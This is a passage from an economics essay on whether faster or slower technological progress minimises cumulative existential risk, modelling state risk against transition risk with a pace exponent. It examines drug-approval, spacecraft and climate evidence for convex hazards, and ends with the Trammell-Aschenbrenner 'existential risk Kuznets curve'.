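$$m < \frac{s}{s+T}$$

The right-hand side is state risk's share of today's hazard, which is two thirds in the example. The safest pace is therefore at least two thirds of the present one, whatever the shape of the transition hazard. Even if slowing by a third made every experiment harmless, the extra time spent with existing technology would add as much risk as the slowdown removed.

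For power functions the limit is tighter. With the numbers in the example, raising the exponent above 3 brings the safest pace slightly below 1, to a minimum of about 0.85 when the exponent is a little over 7, after which it climbs back towards 1. If the exponent is very high, transition risk almost disappears as soon as civilisation goes a little slower than it does now, so there is no reason to slow down further.

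When state risk is small, the safest pace is still above zero but can be very low. Suppose that $\zeta$ is 2 and the state hazard in the example is 0.001 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent. The safest pace then drops from 1.41 to 0.14, about a seventh of civilisation's present pace. As $s$ approaches zero, so does $r^*$. If $s$ is exactly zero, there is no safest positive pace, because halving the pace always lowers the total risk and stopping removes it. A world with very little state risk is therefore much like the perfectly safe one in older models, except that its safest pace is slightly above zero.

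### When the safest pace is finite

The condition for a finite pace is easier to see on a graph of the total hazard rate against the pace. The curve starts at height $s$, the hazard rate of a civilisation that runs no experiments, and rises from there. A straight line from the origin to any point on the curve has a slope equal to the hazard rate divided by the pace, which is the risk per unit of progress. The safest pace is at the point where this line is shallowest. There the line is tangent to the curve, so the two have the same slope.

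If $T(r)$ is the transition hazard at pace $r$, whatever its shape, the tangent condition is

$$T'(r) = \frac{s + T(r)}{r}$$

The left-hand side is the marginal hazard, the extra danger per year from running slightly more experiments per year. The right-hand side is the average hazard, total danger per year divided by units of progress per year. As long as the marginal hazard is below the average, going faster lowers the average. Economists use the same method to find the output that minimises a factory's average cost. State risk corresponds to the rent, which the owner pays even when the factory produces nothing.

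With a linear hazard, the curve is a straight line with slope $k$. The marginal hazard is $k$ at every pace, and the average hazard is $k + s/r$. As the pace rises, the average falls towards $k$ but never reaches it, so no line from the origin is tangent to the curve and going faster always lowers total risk.

It would be natural to assume that any strictly convex hazard has a tangent, since its marginal hazard rises at every pace. This is wrong. Suppose the transition hazard, in percent a year, is

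$$T(r) = \sqrt{1+r^2} - 1$$

This function is strictly convex. At low paces it is close to $r^2/2$, so doubling the pace nearly quadruples the danger. At high paces it is close to $r - 1$, a straight line, and the marginal hazard levels off just below 1. (Something similar might happen if crowding made laboratories more careless, but only up to a point.)

To see when a finite safest pace exists, rearrange the tangent condition as

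$$r\,T'(r) - T(r) = s$$

For this hazard, the left-hand side equals $1 - 1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, which is zero when the pace is zero and rises with the pace but stays below 1. The two sides are equal at a pace of about 1.7 if the state hazard is 0.5 percent a year, and at a pace of about 10 if it is 0.9 percent. If the state hazard is 1 percent a year or more, the two sides are never equal, and every increase in pace lowers total risk even though the hazard from experiments is strictly convex.

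The curve approaches a straight line that meets the vertical axis at $s - 1$. A line from the origin can touch the curve if that point is below the origin, but not otherwise.

For any strictly convex hazard, the left-hand side of the rearranged condition starts at zero and rises with the pace. A finite safest pace exists if the left-hand side eventually reaches $s$. This always happens for power functions with an exponent above 1, because the left-hand side is then $(\zeta-1)\,k\,r^{\zeta}$, which grows without limit. It also happens for any other convex hazard whose marginal danger grows without limit. Strict convexity alone does not guarantee a finite safest pace, so the "can" in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's statement is necessary.

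A hazard can also pass the test without putting any practical limit on speed. In the example with $s/k = 2$, lowering the exponent from 1.1 to 1.01 raises the safest pace from about 15 to about 190. As the exponent approaches 1, the safest pace grows without limit. A society that could at most triple its pace would be safest at full speed whether the exponent was 1.01 or exactly 1.

The linear case includes Gan's model of AI development and the model in a companion paper. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) describes training a stronger system as dangerous in itself, "however fast or slowly the frontier moves". Slower development can reduce risk in these models, but only by giving safety research more time before each new level of capability. Without that benefit, Gan's models would have no finite safest pace.

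If the hazard is convex at some paces and concave at others, the graph can have more than one tangent, and a pace that is safer than its neighbours may not be the safest overall. Suppose the danger from experiments rises steeply with pace at first, then reaches a ceiling. A civilisation on the steep part might reduce its total risk by slowing down a little, but reduce it more by speeding up so much that it spent only a short time at the maximum danger. The algebra doesn't rule out such a ceiling, though few people would want to rely on one.

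### A test for speeding up

Nobody needs to know the safest pace to work out whether the present one is too slow. Suppose civilisation speeds up by 1 percent. It spends 1 percent less time at each level, which saves 1 percent of the total hazard $s + T$. The transition hazard itself rises by about $\zeta$ percent. Total risk therefore falls if $s + T$ is greater than $\zeta\,T$, or

$$s > (\zeta - 1)\,T$$

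Speeding up lowers total risk when the state hazard exceeds $(\zeta - 1)$ times the transition hazard. The test uses both hazards at today's pace, so it doesn't require guessing what would happen if research went ten times as fast. It also works when the transition hazard is not a power function of the pace, with $\zeta$ as the percentage by which that hazard rises when the pace rises by 1 percent from its present value.

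Dividing both sides by $T$ shows that the present pace is too slow if $\zeta$ is less than the total hazard divided by the transition hazard.

| Transition risk as a share of today's hazard | Present pace is too slow if the exponent is below |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 |
| 20 percent | 5 |
| 33 percent | 3 |
| 50 percent | 2 |
| 80 percent | 1.25 |

The one published illustration of such a split is in the discussion under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, where Trammell imagined a current hazard rate of 1 percent per century and said that halting growth might lower it to "0.8% or something". State risk would then make up 80 percent of today's hazard, and transition risk the other 20 percent. When another participant asked where the numbers came from, Trammell explained that they merely put figures on the guess that existing dangers make up "most" of the hazard, so they are not an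 estimate.

With state risk at 80 percent of the hazard, the present pace is too slow if the exponent is below 5. At an exponent of 5, doubling the pace of research would multiply its danger per year by 32. The safest pace would be twice the present one with an exponent of 2, and 26 percent faster than the present one with an exponent of 3. Even with an extremely high exponent, slowing down by more than a fifth would raise total risk, because state risk makes up so much of the hazard.

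The participant who had asked started from Ord's figure of 19 percent a century, falling to between 0.3 and 4 percent after a halt. If today's hazard split the same way, transition risk would be between 79 and 98 percent of the total. The present pace would then be too fast for any exponent above about 1.27, or above about 1.02 if transition risk were 98 percent. With an exponent of 2, the safest pace would be roughly between an eighth and a half of the present one.

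So two people could agree completely on the shape of the hazard and still disagree on whether to double or halve the pace. Trammell is right that Ord's figure does not describe today's hazard, but it is a warning that the split may soon change. If the coming decades bring much more dangerous experiments, a test that supports speeding up today could then support slowing down.

Another participant in the thread suggested that the hazard might fall after a halt because people would keep working on safety, such as by developing clean energy or improving relations between the United States and China. This would be beneficial, but the test should exclude it because the transition hazard is the part that would disappear as soon as experiments stopped. Any later decline would come from continuing some kinds of progress while halting others, which changes the path of progress rather than its pace.

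### How the safest pace changes over time

The safest pace depends on the ratio $s/k$ at each technology level, and there is no reason to expect this ratio to stay constant. If $\zeta$ is 2, a tenfold rise in state risk multiplies the safest pace by about 3.2, while a tenfold rise in the danger of experiments divides it by the same factor. If both rise tenfold, the safest pace does not change, even though the world is far more dangerous. Civilisation should therefore move quickly through a dangerous period if the danger comes mainly from things that already exist, but slowly if it comes mainly from the next experiments.

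The participant who cited Ord made part of this point. They would worry less about growth stopping now than about growth stopping after someone had invented a technology that was dangerous but didn't increase growth. Such an invention raises $s(A)$ at the level where civilisation would be stuck, and so raises the safest pace from there.

A worked example shows how much the safest pace can change. Let $g$ be the growth rate of technology, so 2 percent a year is 0.02, and suppose the hazard rate is

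$$\frac{0.001}{A} + 1.25\,g^2$$

with $A$ starting at 1. State risk begins at 0.1 percent a year and halves every time technology doubles. At 2 percent growth, transition risk is 1.25 × 0.0004 = 0.0005, or 0.05 percent a year. The starting position is thus the same as in the earlier example with an exponent of 2, if the present pace is 2 percent growth.

Since $g$ is $r/A$, this is the usual hazard function with $k(A) = 1.25/A^2$. It is easiest to measure progress in percentage terms, because a given percentage increase in technology then takes a time proportional to $1/g$. The safest growth rate minimises $0.001/(Ag) + 1.25\,g$, which gives

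$$g^* = \sqrt{\frac{0.001}{1.25\,A}} \approx \frac{0.0283}{\sqrt{A}}$$

The safest path starts with growth of about 2.8 percent a year, or 1.41 times 2 percent. Growth then slows as technology advances and state risk falls. After about 70 years, technology is four times its starting level and growth has halved to 1.4 percent. Growth is about 0.7 percent after 200 years and about 0.2 percent after 1,000 years. Progress never stops, and the technology level eventually rises in proportion to the square of the elapsed time.

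On this path, state and transition risk are always equal, as they must be at the safest pace when the exponent is 2. The total hazard rate is therefore $0.002/A$. It starts at 0.2 percent a year and falls quickly enough to keep cumulative risk to about 0.14. This gives an 87 percent chance of surviving indefinitely, the highest of any path under this hazard function.

| Path | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives indefinitely |
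|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 90 percent | 37 percent | 0.005 percent | 0 |
| Constant 2 percent growth | 91 percent | 58 percent | 0.6 percent | 0 |
| Safest growth rate at each level | 92 percent | 88 percent | 87 percent | 87 percent |

Over the first century, the three paths differ too little for anyone living through it to tell from the outcome which one they were on. Under constant 2 percent growth, state risk soon becomes negligible and adds up to only 0.05 over all time. But the transition hazard stays at 0.05 percent a year for as long as growth continues, so catastrophe is certain in the long run. The same is true of any other constant growth rate above zero, although slower growth delays the catastrophe.

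Constant 2 percent growth is slower than the safest rate for about the first 35 years, until technology has doubled, and faster than the safest rate after that. Civilisation would therefore reduce its total risk by going faster now and slower later, which a debate between people who want faster progress and people who want slower progress could miss.

Slowing down too sharply is also fatal. If technology rises by the same amount every year, total transition risk is finite, but total state risk still grows without limit. Civilisation can survive only if technology grows faster than that, but not at a constant percentage rate for ever. Many paths between these two extremes give it some chance of survival.

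All of this depends on the assumption that state risk is inversely proportional to the technology level, which is open to Thorstad's objection.

### When no path permits survival

If some technology level carried no state risk at all, civilisation could aim for that level and stop there. If every level carries some, stopping anywhere leads to certain catastrophe, and survival is possible only on a path that goes on for ever with a finite total risk. Substituting $r^*$ into the risk per unit of progress gives the lowest possible risk at each level. For an exponent of 2, the result is

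$$2\sqrt{s(A)\,k(A)}$$

For other exponents above 1, the minimum risk at each level is a constant multiplied by $s^{1-1/\zeta}\,k^{1/\zeta}$. If the sum of these minimum risks over all future levels is infinite, no pace can save civilisation.

This can happen if state risk never falls towards zero, just as when there is no transition risk. (The only exception would be passing through infinitely many levels of technology in a finite time.) In the worked example, suppose state risk stays at 0.1 percent a year instead of falling. The formula still gives a "safest" growth rate of 2.8 percent, but the hazard rate at that pace is 0.2 percent a year, so civilisation can expect to last 500 years. If it stopped growing, it could expect to last 1,000. The formula minimises the risk of each step forward, which is a sensible aim only if the steps eventually make civilisation safe.

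Survival can be impossible even if state risk falls to zero. Suppose state risk falls to a quarter of its starting value after technology doubles once, a ninth after two doublings, a sixteenth after three, and so on. If experiments were harmless, steady growth of 2 percent a year would give a good chance of surviving indefinitely. With the transition hazard $1.25\,g^2$, however, the minimum risk of each further doubling falls only in proportion to one over the number of doublings, so the total risk is infinite. Growth fast enough to escape state risk creates too much transition risk, while slower growth leaves civilisation exposed to state risk for too long.

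A linear hazard can rule out long-term survival where a convex one allows it. If the transition hazard in the worked example is instead $0.025\,g$, which is also 0.05 percent a year at 2 percent growth, every doubling of technology adds about 0.017 to cumulative risk, at any pace. Catastrophe is then eventually certain if civilisation stops, because some state risk always remains, and also if it keeps doubling its technology for ever, because the added risks accumulate without limit. The convex hazard allowed an 87 percent chance of survival, because it makes each discovery much safer when progress is slow, and a civilisation that has already made itself fairly safe can afford to slow down. With a linear hazard, survival would require the discoveries themselves to become less dangerous.

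Convexity usually weakens the case for faster progress because it limits how fast the safest pace can be. In this example, it is also the only reason civilisation has a chance of surviving in the long term.

### Consumption and safety below the safest pace

Trammell and Aschenbrenner claim that consumption and safety do not conflict below the risk-minimising rate. Faster progress brings every level of technology sooner, and more advanced technology makes higher consumption possible. Below the risk-minimising rate, faster progress also lowers cumulative risk. Anyone who cared about consumption, survival or both would therefore want to speed up, however they weighed the two.

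Faster progress raises consumption, but it lowers cumulative risk only until civilisation reaches the safest pace, and raises it beyond that. Anyone who values both safety and consumption would therefore want to go at least that fast, and most would want to go at least slightly faster. Risk changes little near the safest pace. With an exponent of 2, going 10 percent faster than that pace raises the risk per unit of progress by less than half a percent.

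Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that the risk-minimising rate "may easily be high". This follows from the formula if most of today's hazard is state risk or if the exponent is close to 1. But if experiments already account for half of the hazard and the exponent is above 2, the present pace is too fast. Whether the absence of a trade-off matters in practice depends on whether civilisation is moving faster or slower than the safest pace.

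The claim also concerns only cumulative risk, not risk in the near future. At the start of the worked example, raising growth from 1 to 2 percent a year lowers total risk but raises the current hazard rate from about 0.11 to 0.15 percent a year. People who give much more weight to the next few decades than to later centuries might reasonably refuse the faster growth, even though both pace and risk are below the point where the trade-off is supposed to begin.

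Faster research may also reduce consumption at first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) treat the growth of technology as given from outside, so nobody gives up anything to obtain it. Real research uses scientists and equipment that could have produced something else. A society that moved a tenth of its workforce into laboratories would initially consume less, and would have to weigh that loss against higher consumption later and a better chance of survival.

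## What makes the hazard linear, convex or concave

The hazard from experiments is the number of experiments per year multiplied by the danger of each one. Its shape therefore depends on how the danger of each experiment changes as people run more of them. The hazard is linear if that danger stays the same, convex if it rises and concave if it falls.

### Independent experiments

Suppose every experiment has the same probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, whatever else is going on. The chance of surviving a year with $r$ experiments is $(1-p)^r$. Since the chance of survival is also $e$ to the power of minus the hazard, the hazard is

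$$-r\,\ln(1-p)$$

which is exactly proportional to $r$ and close to $pr$ when $p$ is small. The probability of catastrophe rises slightly less than proportionally, but this doesn't make the hazard concave.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat pace as neutral as long as the risk of an experiment doesn't depend on how many others are happening at the same time. This condition is weaker than statistical independence. Suppose nobody knows whether a certain class of virus experiments is harmless or carries a 1 percent risk each time. The outcomes are correlated, since a long run without accidents suggests the whole class is harmless. But in either case, a hundred such experiments carry the same total risk at any pace. The uncertainty makes pace matter only if people would use the early results to change or cancel later experiments.

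### Interactions between experiments

Experiments that overlap in time can make each other more dangerous. For example, an accident at one laboratory might occupy the emergency teams that another laboratory needs.

Suppose people start $r$ experiments a year at random times and each lasts $d$ years. An experiment overlaps with any other that starts up to $d$ years before or after it, so it has $2dr$ overlaps on average. Multiplying by $r$ and halving the result, to avoid counting each pair twice, gives $dr^2$ overlapping pairs a year. If each pair adds a probability $q$ of catastrophe, the transition hazard is

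$$pr + q\,d\,r^2$$

Doubling the pace doubles the first term and quadruples the second. The hazard's exponent therefore changes with the pace, and at any given pace it equals 1 plus the share of the hazard that comes from interactions. If interactions cause a tenth of today's transition hazard, the exponent today is 1.1. At ten times the pace, they would cause slightly more than half of it, and the exponent would be about 1.5. Someone who extrapolated from today's exponent, even if they had measured it accurately, would therefore underestimate the hazard at a much faster pace.

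Counting one experiment as one unit of progress, the total risk per unit is

$$\frac{s}{r} + p + q\,d\,r$$

The safest pace is $\sqrt{s/(qd)}$, which does not depend on $p$. If each experiment on its own is a hundred times as dangerous in one civilisation as in another, but state risk and interactions are the same, both civilisations have the same safest pace. The first is much less likely to survive, but going slower than that pace would not improve its chances.

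Dangerous combinations of technologies make some technology levels more dangerous than others, but they are not the kind of interaction that would make the hazard convex in pace. For example, cheap gene synthesis and software for designing proteins might be far more dangerous together than separately. Once both exist, though, they remain available, so the combination is equally dangerous whether people invented them twenty years apart or in the same year.

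Duplicated work can make the hazard convex even when experiments don't interact. If new ideas rise only with the square root of the number of scientists, as in the earlier example from Jones's richer model, doubling the speed of progress takes four times as many scientists. The extra scientists add to the hazard only if the danger lies in the work, such as handling a pathogen that might escape, rather than in the discoveries themselves. Doubling the speed then quadruples the hazard, so the exponent is 2.

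### Limits on review

Safety review can make the hazard convex if the number of reviewers stays the same while the number of experiments grows. Suppose reviewers can examine ten experiments a year, and any others go ahead without review. A reviewed experiment carries a risk of 0.01 percent and an unreviewed one a risk of 0.1 percent. The last column of the table adds a state hazard of 0.1 percent a year.

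| Experiments a year | Hazard from experiments, percent a year | Risk per experiment, percent | Risk per experiment including state risk, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 1.10 | 0.055 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 3.10 | 0.078 | 0.08 |

The hazard is linear up to ten experiments a year, but doubling the pace from ten to twenty multiplies it by eleven. The safest pace is exactly ten a year for any state hazard (the danger from existing technology) between zero and 0.9 percent a year. Above 0.9 percent, existing technology is so dangerous that going faster always lowers total risk, even with most experiments unreviewed.

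A society can't tell from its experience below the limit what will happen above it. If it had gradually gone from five experiments a year to ten, it would have seen a linear hazard and might conclude that pace doesn't matter, even though pace would matter a great deal if it sped up much further.

Reviewers might instead look at every experiment but spend less time on each. Suppose a full week of review cuts the risk of an experiment to a tenth, and each day reduces it by the same proportion. Doubling the pace leaves half a week for each review, which cuts the risk only to about a third. Each experiment is then about 3.2 times as dangerous, and the yearly hazard is about 6.3 times as high. Doubling the pace again makes each experiment only another 1.8 times as dangerous, because the risk is approaching that of an unreviewed experiment.

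All of this assumes that experiments can go ahead without proper review. If researchers have to wait for review, the reviewers' capacity limits the pace and the hazard stays linear. It also stays linear if the number of reviewers grows with the number of experiments. Drug companies in the United States, for instance, pay fees that help fund the review of their applications. Fixed capacity is therefore a better reason to worry about a sudden acceleration than about a high pace that society has had decades to prepare for.

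### Institutions that lag behind

Laws, professional habits and emergency plans often suit the technology of some years ago. Suppose they always lag $L$ years behind. If technology advances at a steady pace $r$, the gap is $rL$, so doubling the pace doubles the gap.

A gap that widens with speed is not enough to make the hazard convex. Suppose the danger per year is proportional to the gap and the lag is ten years. A civilisation that crosses fifty technology levels at one level a year has a gap of ten levels for fifty years. At two levels a year, the gap is twenty levels for twenty-five years. The cumulative risk is the same, because the gap is twice as wide but lasts half as long.

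The hazard can be convex for either of two reasons. A gap twice as wide may be more than twice as dangerous per year, which is plausible if institutions can cope with a little unfamiliar technology but fail when there is too much of it. Or the gap may make each new experiment more dangerous. The exponent is then 2, because the danger of each experiment is proportional to $rL$ and there are $r$ experiments a year.

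Each experiment could become more dangerous as researchers run more of them per year if they learn from earlier results, but only after a delay. If it takes two years to find out what went wrong in an experiment, researchers who run five a year start each one without knowing what went wrong in the last ten. If they run ten a year, that number rises to twenty.

2PM argues for speed on the grounds that organisations facing high stakes become more stable by learning and building faster. The timing of lessons matters for this argument. If lessons come from completed experiments and are available immediately, a fast civilisation and a slow one know the same amount when they reach a given technology level. Learning then makes later experiments safer whatever the pace. If lessons are delayed, the faster civilisation knows less at each level, so learning becomes a reason for the hazard to be convex.

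Institutions may also have a limit on how fast they can adapt, instead of a fixed lag. The gap between them and technology then keeps widening for as long as technology moves faster than that limit. The hazard depends on how long this has gone on as well as on the current pace, so no pace exponent can describe it.

### Protection that covers everything at once

Some safety measures protect against every experiment under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater to detect pandemics early, which reduces the risk from biological experiments by the same proportion no matter how many there are. They contrast this with safety equipment that each laboratory needs separately.

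Wastewater monitoring avoids the problem of overworked reviewers, but it doesn't by itself make the hazard concave. If monitoring halves the danger of every experiment, it halves the hazard at every pace, so a linear hazard stays linear. The hazard becomes concave only if the protection gets stronger as the pace rises.

The hazard can be concave if a society has a fixed sum to spend on monitoring its next hundred experiments. The money must last ten years at ten experiments a year but only five at twenty, so doubling the pace lets the society spend twice as much each year. If doubling the yearly spending makes each experiment about 30 percent less dangerous, doubling the pace multiplies the hazard by about 1.4 instead of 2, which gives an exponent of about 0.5. The same sum spent on laboratory equipment would buy the same protection for each experiment at any pace. A planner who is free to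 choose the budget may also spend more on shared protection when there are more experiments.

### How to recognise convexity in data

Nobody has measured the pace exponent for existential risk, because no existential catastrophe has occurred and nobody could collect the data after one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if plausible models disagree about whether acceleration is safe, only evidence can settle the question. Evidence about the exponent therefore has to come from smaller harms.

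Since even a linear hazard produces more accidents in busier years, the relevant quantity is harm per step, such as deaths per drug approved or failures per spacecraft launched. If the pace and the harm per step both change between two periods, and nothing else relevant does, the exponent is

$$\zeta = 1 + \frac{\ln(\text{ratio of harm per step})}{\ln(\text{ratio of pace})}$$

If the pace doubles and each step becomes 10 percent more harmful, harm per year rises by 120 percent, compared with 100 percent under a linear hazard. The exponent is about 1.14.

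### Drug approvals

Drug approvals come closer to a test than most activities, because researchers can count both the approvals and the harm associated with each drug. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for reviewing applications, now about ten months for an ordinary drug and six for a priority one. *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines and that drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems later.

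The original rates, 14 percent for drugs approved near the deadline and 3 percent for others, were disputed at once. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the FDA could not reproduce them, and that one of its officials pointed out that most new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, but replied that the FDA had missed many too.

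Carpenter's corrected figures, reported in Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*, cover drugs approved from 1993 to 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline, 15 percent later received a black-box warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed warnings could change the result considerably.

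A larger follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again linked approvals just before a deadline with more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the data contained clear errors and the analysis omitted obvious confounding factors. After correcting both, they found that the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Some of the harm may also be impossible for any reviewer to foresee. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that drugs with priority review or an initial boxed warning had more serious problems later, but other easily measured information from the review generally did not predict them.

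Even if Carpenter is right, the deadline studies provide little evidence about the exponent. They rightly measure harm per drug, but nearness to a deadline is a poor measure of pace. A drug approved just before a ten-month deadline has had a longer review than one approved after seven months. The result may show that hurrying at the end of a review is dangerous without showing that approving more drugs per year makes each one more dangerous.

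Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, come closer to measuring pace because they compare busy periods with quiet ones. They studied 3,312 US applications approved between 1980 and 2016, along with 4,871 approvals in Europe and Asia. In the United States, 15 percent of approvals came in December, nearly twice as many as in an average month, although the agency's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers were finishing pending applications before the holidays.

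Drugs approved in December also had about 20 percent more reported adverse effects per drug than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. This rise in harm per step is what we would expect if the hazard were convex rather than linear.

Approvals also surge in the last ten days of each month and in the week before Thanksgiving. The table converts the US results into exponents. The Thanksgiving pace is approximate.

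| Busy period | Approvals compared with other periods | Reported adverse effects per drug compared with other drugs | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 1.95 times | 1.23 times | about 1.3 |
| Last ten days of the month | 1.46 times | 1.24 times | about 1.6 |
| Week before Thanksgiving | about 1.5 times | 2.4 times | above 3 |

All three exponents are above 1, but they differ too much to be measurements of one underlying number. Approvals rose by about the same proportion at the end of the month as before Thanksgiving, but adverse effects per drug rose far more before Thanksgiving. Something other than the number of approvals must have contributed, perhaps the approach of a long weekend.

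There is some further evidence that the busy periods themselves matter. Drugs approved in Europe in the week before Thanksgiving, which is an ordinary week there, had no more adverse effects than usual. In years when December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10 percent more reported adverse effects. If the share rises from 15 to 24 percent, that implies an exponent of about 1.2, close to the figure from the comparison between months.

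Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, so reviewers do not seem to save difficult cases for the end of the year. Companies also do not seem to time their riskiest applications for a December decision, since drugs with December deadlines had no more adverse effects than others. The difference remained after adjusting for the size of the US market, which matters because drugs taken by more people attract more reports.

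A harder problem is that the surge may itself result from careless review. If reviewers approve doubtful drugs in December to clear a backlog, carelessness raises both the number of approvals and the harm per drug. An agency that doubled its approvals by hiring twice as many reviewers might see no increase in harm per drug. The data do not include the dates of rejections, so Cohen and colleagues could not tell how much work reviewers had in December.

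The distinction between harm per step and harm per year matters for their proposal that regulators could limit approvals in any month to twice the average of the previous eleven. Moving approvals from December to other months makes the drugs safer on average if the hazard is convex, but would only move the harm if it were linear. Cohen and colleagues' lowest estimate of deaths from rushed reviews, about 1,400 a year in the United States and Europe, counts only the excess harm per December drug, so it is roughly the number that spreading out the reviews might prevent. If the hazard were concave, bunching approvals would be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that in that case, rapid switching between fast and slow growth carries less risk than steady growth over the same period.

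### Spacecraft and the climate

Spacecraft offer another measure of harm per step. In the 1990s, NASA tried to build small missions "faster, better, cheaper", and several failed. *A Complexity-Based Risk Assessment of Low-Cost Planetary Missions* (Bearden, 2003) scored spacecraft for complexity and compared the scores with their development time and cost. Missions that failed or only partly succeeded tended to have had too little time, money or both for their complexity.

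Bearden's result is evidence that rushing a project makes it more likely to fail, although there were few failures, and short schedules often went with small budgets. But a space agency with enough engineers could complete more projects per year without spending less time on each, for example by building ten spacecraft at once. The result therefore supports convexity only if faster progress leaves less time for each step, as it does when the number of engineers or reviewers is fixed.

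Climate economists have had to choose a shape for damage that depends on the speed of warming. *Optimal Carbon Emissions Trajectories When Damages Depend on the Rate or Level of Global Warming* (Peck and Teisberg, 1994) uses an economic model to compare damage from the rate of warming with damage from its level. It finds that the best path for emissions depends more on how nonlinear the damage is than on which of the two causes it. The paper assumes the shape of the damage and works out the consequences. As with experiments, faster warming makes each degree more harmful only if damage per year rises more than proportionally with the rate.

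Researchers can use climate models to run the same change at different speeds. Stocker and Schmittner (1997), in *Influence of CO2 Emission Rates on the Stability of the Thermohaline Circulation*, did this for the ocean currents that carry heat into the North Atlantic. When carbon dioxide in their model rose to 750 parts per million within about a century, the circulation shut down permanently. When it rose to the same level more slowly, the circulation only weakened. Scientists now call this kind of collapse rate-induced tipping. It happens when conditions change faster than a system can adjust, even though the system could have survived the same change at a slower pace.

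This comparison holds the total change fixed and varies only the speed, so it clearly shows a higher pace causing more harm per step. It also shows how a lag can produce a sharp threshold, with little danger below a critical rate and a great deal above it. But it comes from a simplified model of one physical system, so it doesn't indicate where such a threshold might lie for laboratories or governments.

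## How a safety policy changes the effect of pace

The calculations so far assume that the technology level and the pace alone determine the danger. But people can also reduce danger by paying for protection or by banning risky products, and they have more reason to do so when research speeds up. If they respond strongly enough, a faster pace can lower the risk of each step forward even when the hazard is convex.

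### A planner who gives up consumption

Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a planner who decides how much consumption society should give up for the sake of safety. The technology level $A$ now also measures the most that society could consume. The planner permits a share $x$ of this, between 0 and 1, so actual consumption is $C = Ax$. Giving up the rest might mean banning a profitable but risky production process or paying people to watch for new diseases. The hazard rate, $\delta$, is

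$$\delta = \bar{\delta}\,A^{\alpha}\,r^{\zeta}\,x^{\beta}$$

The constant $\bar{\delta}$ sets the overall scale of the danger, and $\alpha$ determines how the danger changes as technology advances. Together they replace $k(A)$ in the earlier formula. The pace $r$ and the pace exponent $\zeta$ mean the same as before, and setting $\zeta$ to 0 still gives state risk.

The new exponent, $\beta$, measures how strongly the hazard responds when society gives up consumption. If $\beta$ is 2, limiting consumption to 90 percent of what is possible lowers the hazard to 81 percent of its maximum, and limiting it to 80 percent lowers the hazard to 64 percent. The second 10-point cut in consumption reduces the hazard slightly less than the first, and further equal cuts have diminishing effects for any $\beta$ above 1.

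For state risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$. To see why, suppose society keeps consumption fixed at $C$ and spends all the gains from new technology on safety. Then $x = C/A$, and the hazard is $\bar{\delta}\,A^{\alpha-\beta}\,C^{\beta}$, which falls as technology advances only if $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$. Otherwise society could become safer only by consuming less, and long-term survival would require consumption to fall towards zero.

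The planner maximises expected utility over all future years and discounts later years at a rate $\rho$. The utility of consumption is

$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma}$$

or the logarithm of $C$ if $\gamma$ is 1. The curvature $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. With $\gamma = 1.5$, utility is 1 when consumption is 4 and 1.8 when it is 100, and it can never exceed 2. The units are such that living with a consumption of 1 is no better than being dead.

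### Why the hazard rises and then falls

If the planner permits 1 percent more consumption, people gain utility in proportion to $C^{1-\gamma}$. The hazard also rises by $\beta$ percent, which costs $\beta\,\delta\,v$ in the same units, where $v$ is the value of civilisation's future, meaning all the expected and discounted utility still to come. When the planner has set $x$ correctly, the gain and the cost are equal:

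$$C^{1-\gamma} = \beta\,\delta\,v$$

In a poor society the left-hand side is larger even when $x$ is 1. Extra consumption is so valuable that the planner permits all of it, and the hazard rises as new technology arrives. As consumption grows, another 1 percent becomes less valuable. If $\gamma$ is 1.5, quadrupling consumption halves that value. Growth also makes the future more valuable, so society has more to lose. Eventually the planner starts to hold consumption below its maximum, and the hazard then falls.

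Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Economists have since applied his idea to pollution. The existential risk curve gives Thorstad a reason to expect risk to fall even if later technologies are no safer in themselves.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the same change as a "pivot to safety" but concludes, more cautiously, that if richer societies give up growth for safety, safety may already deserve more attention than faster growth. Even so, growth in Jones's richer model is not harmful in itself, but it uses inventors who could otherwise work on safety.

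Long-term survival requires the hazard to fall quickly enough for cumulative risk to be finite. The equation above can be rearranged as $\delta = C^{1-\gamma}/(\beta v)$, so how quickly the hazard falls depends on $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so $v$ levels off and the hazard falls in proportion to $C^{1-\gamma}$. Consumption grows by a steady percentage in the long run, so the hazard also falls by a steady percentage. Cumulative risk is then finite, and civilisation has some chance of lasting indefinitely.

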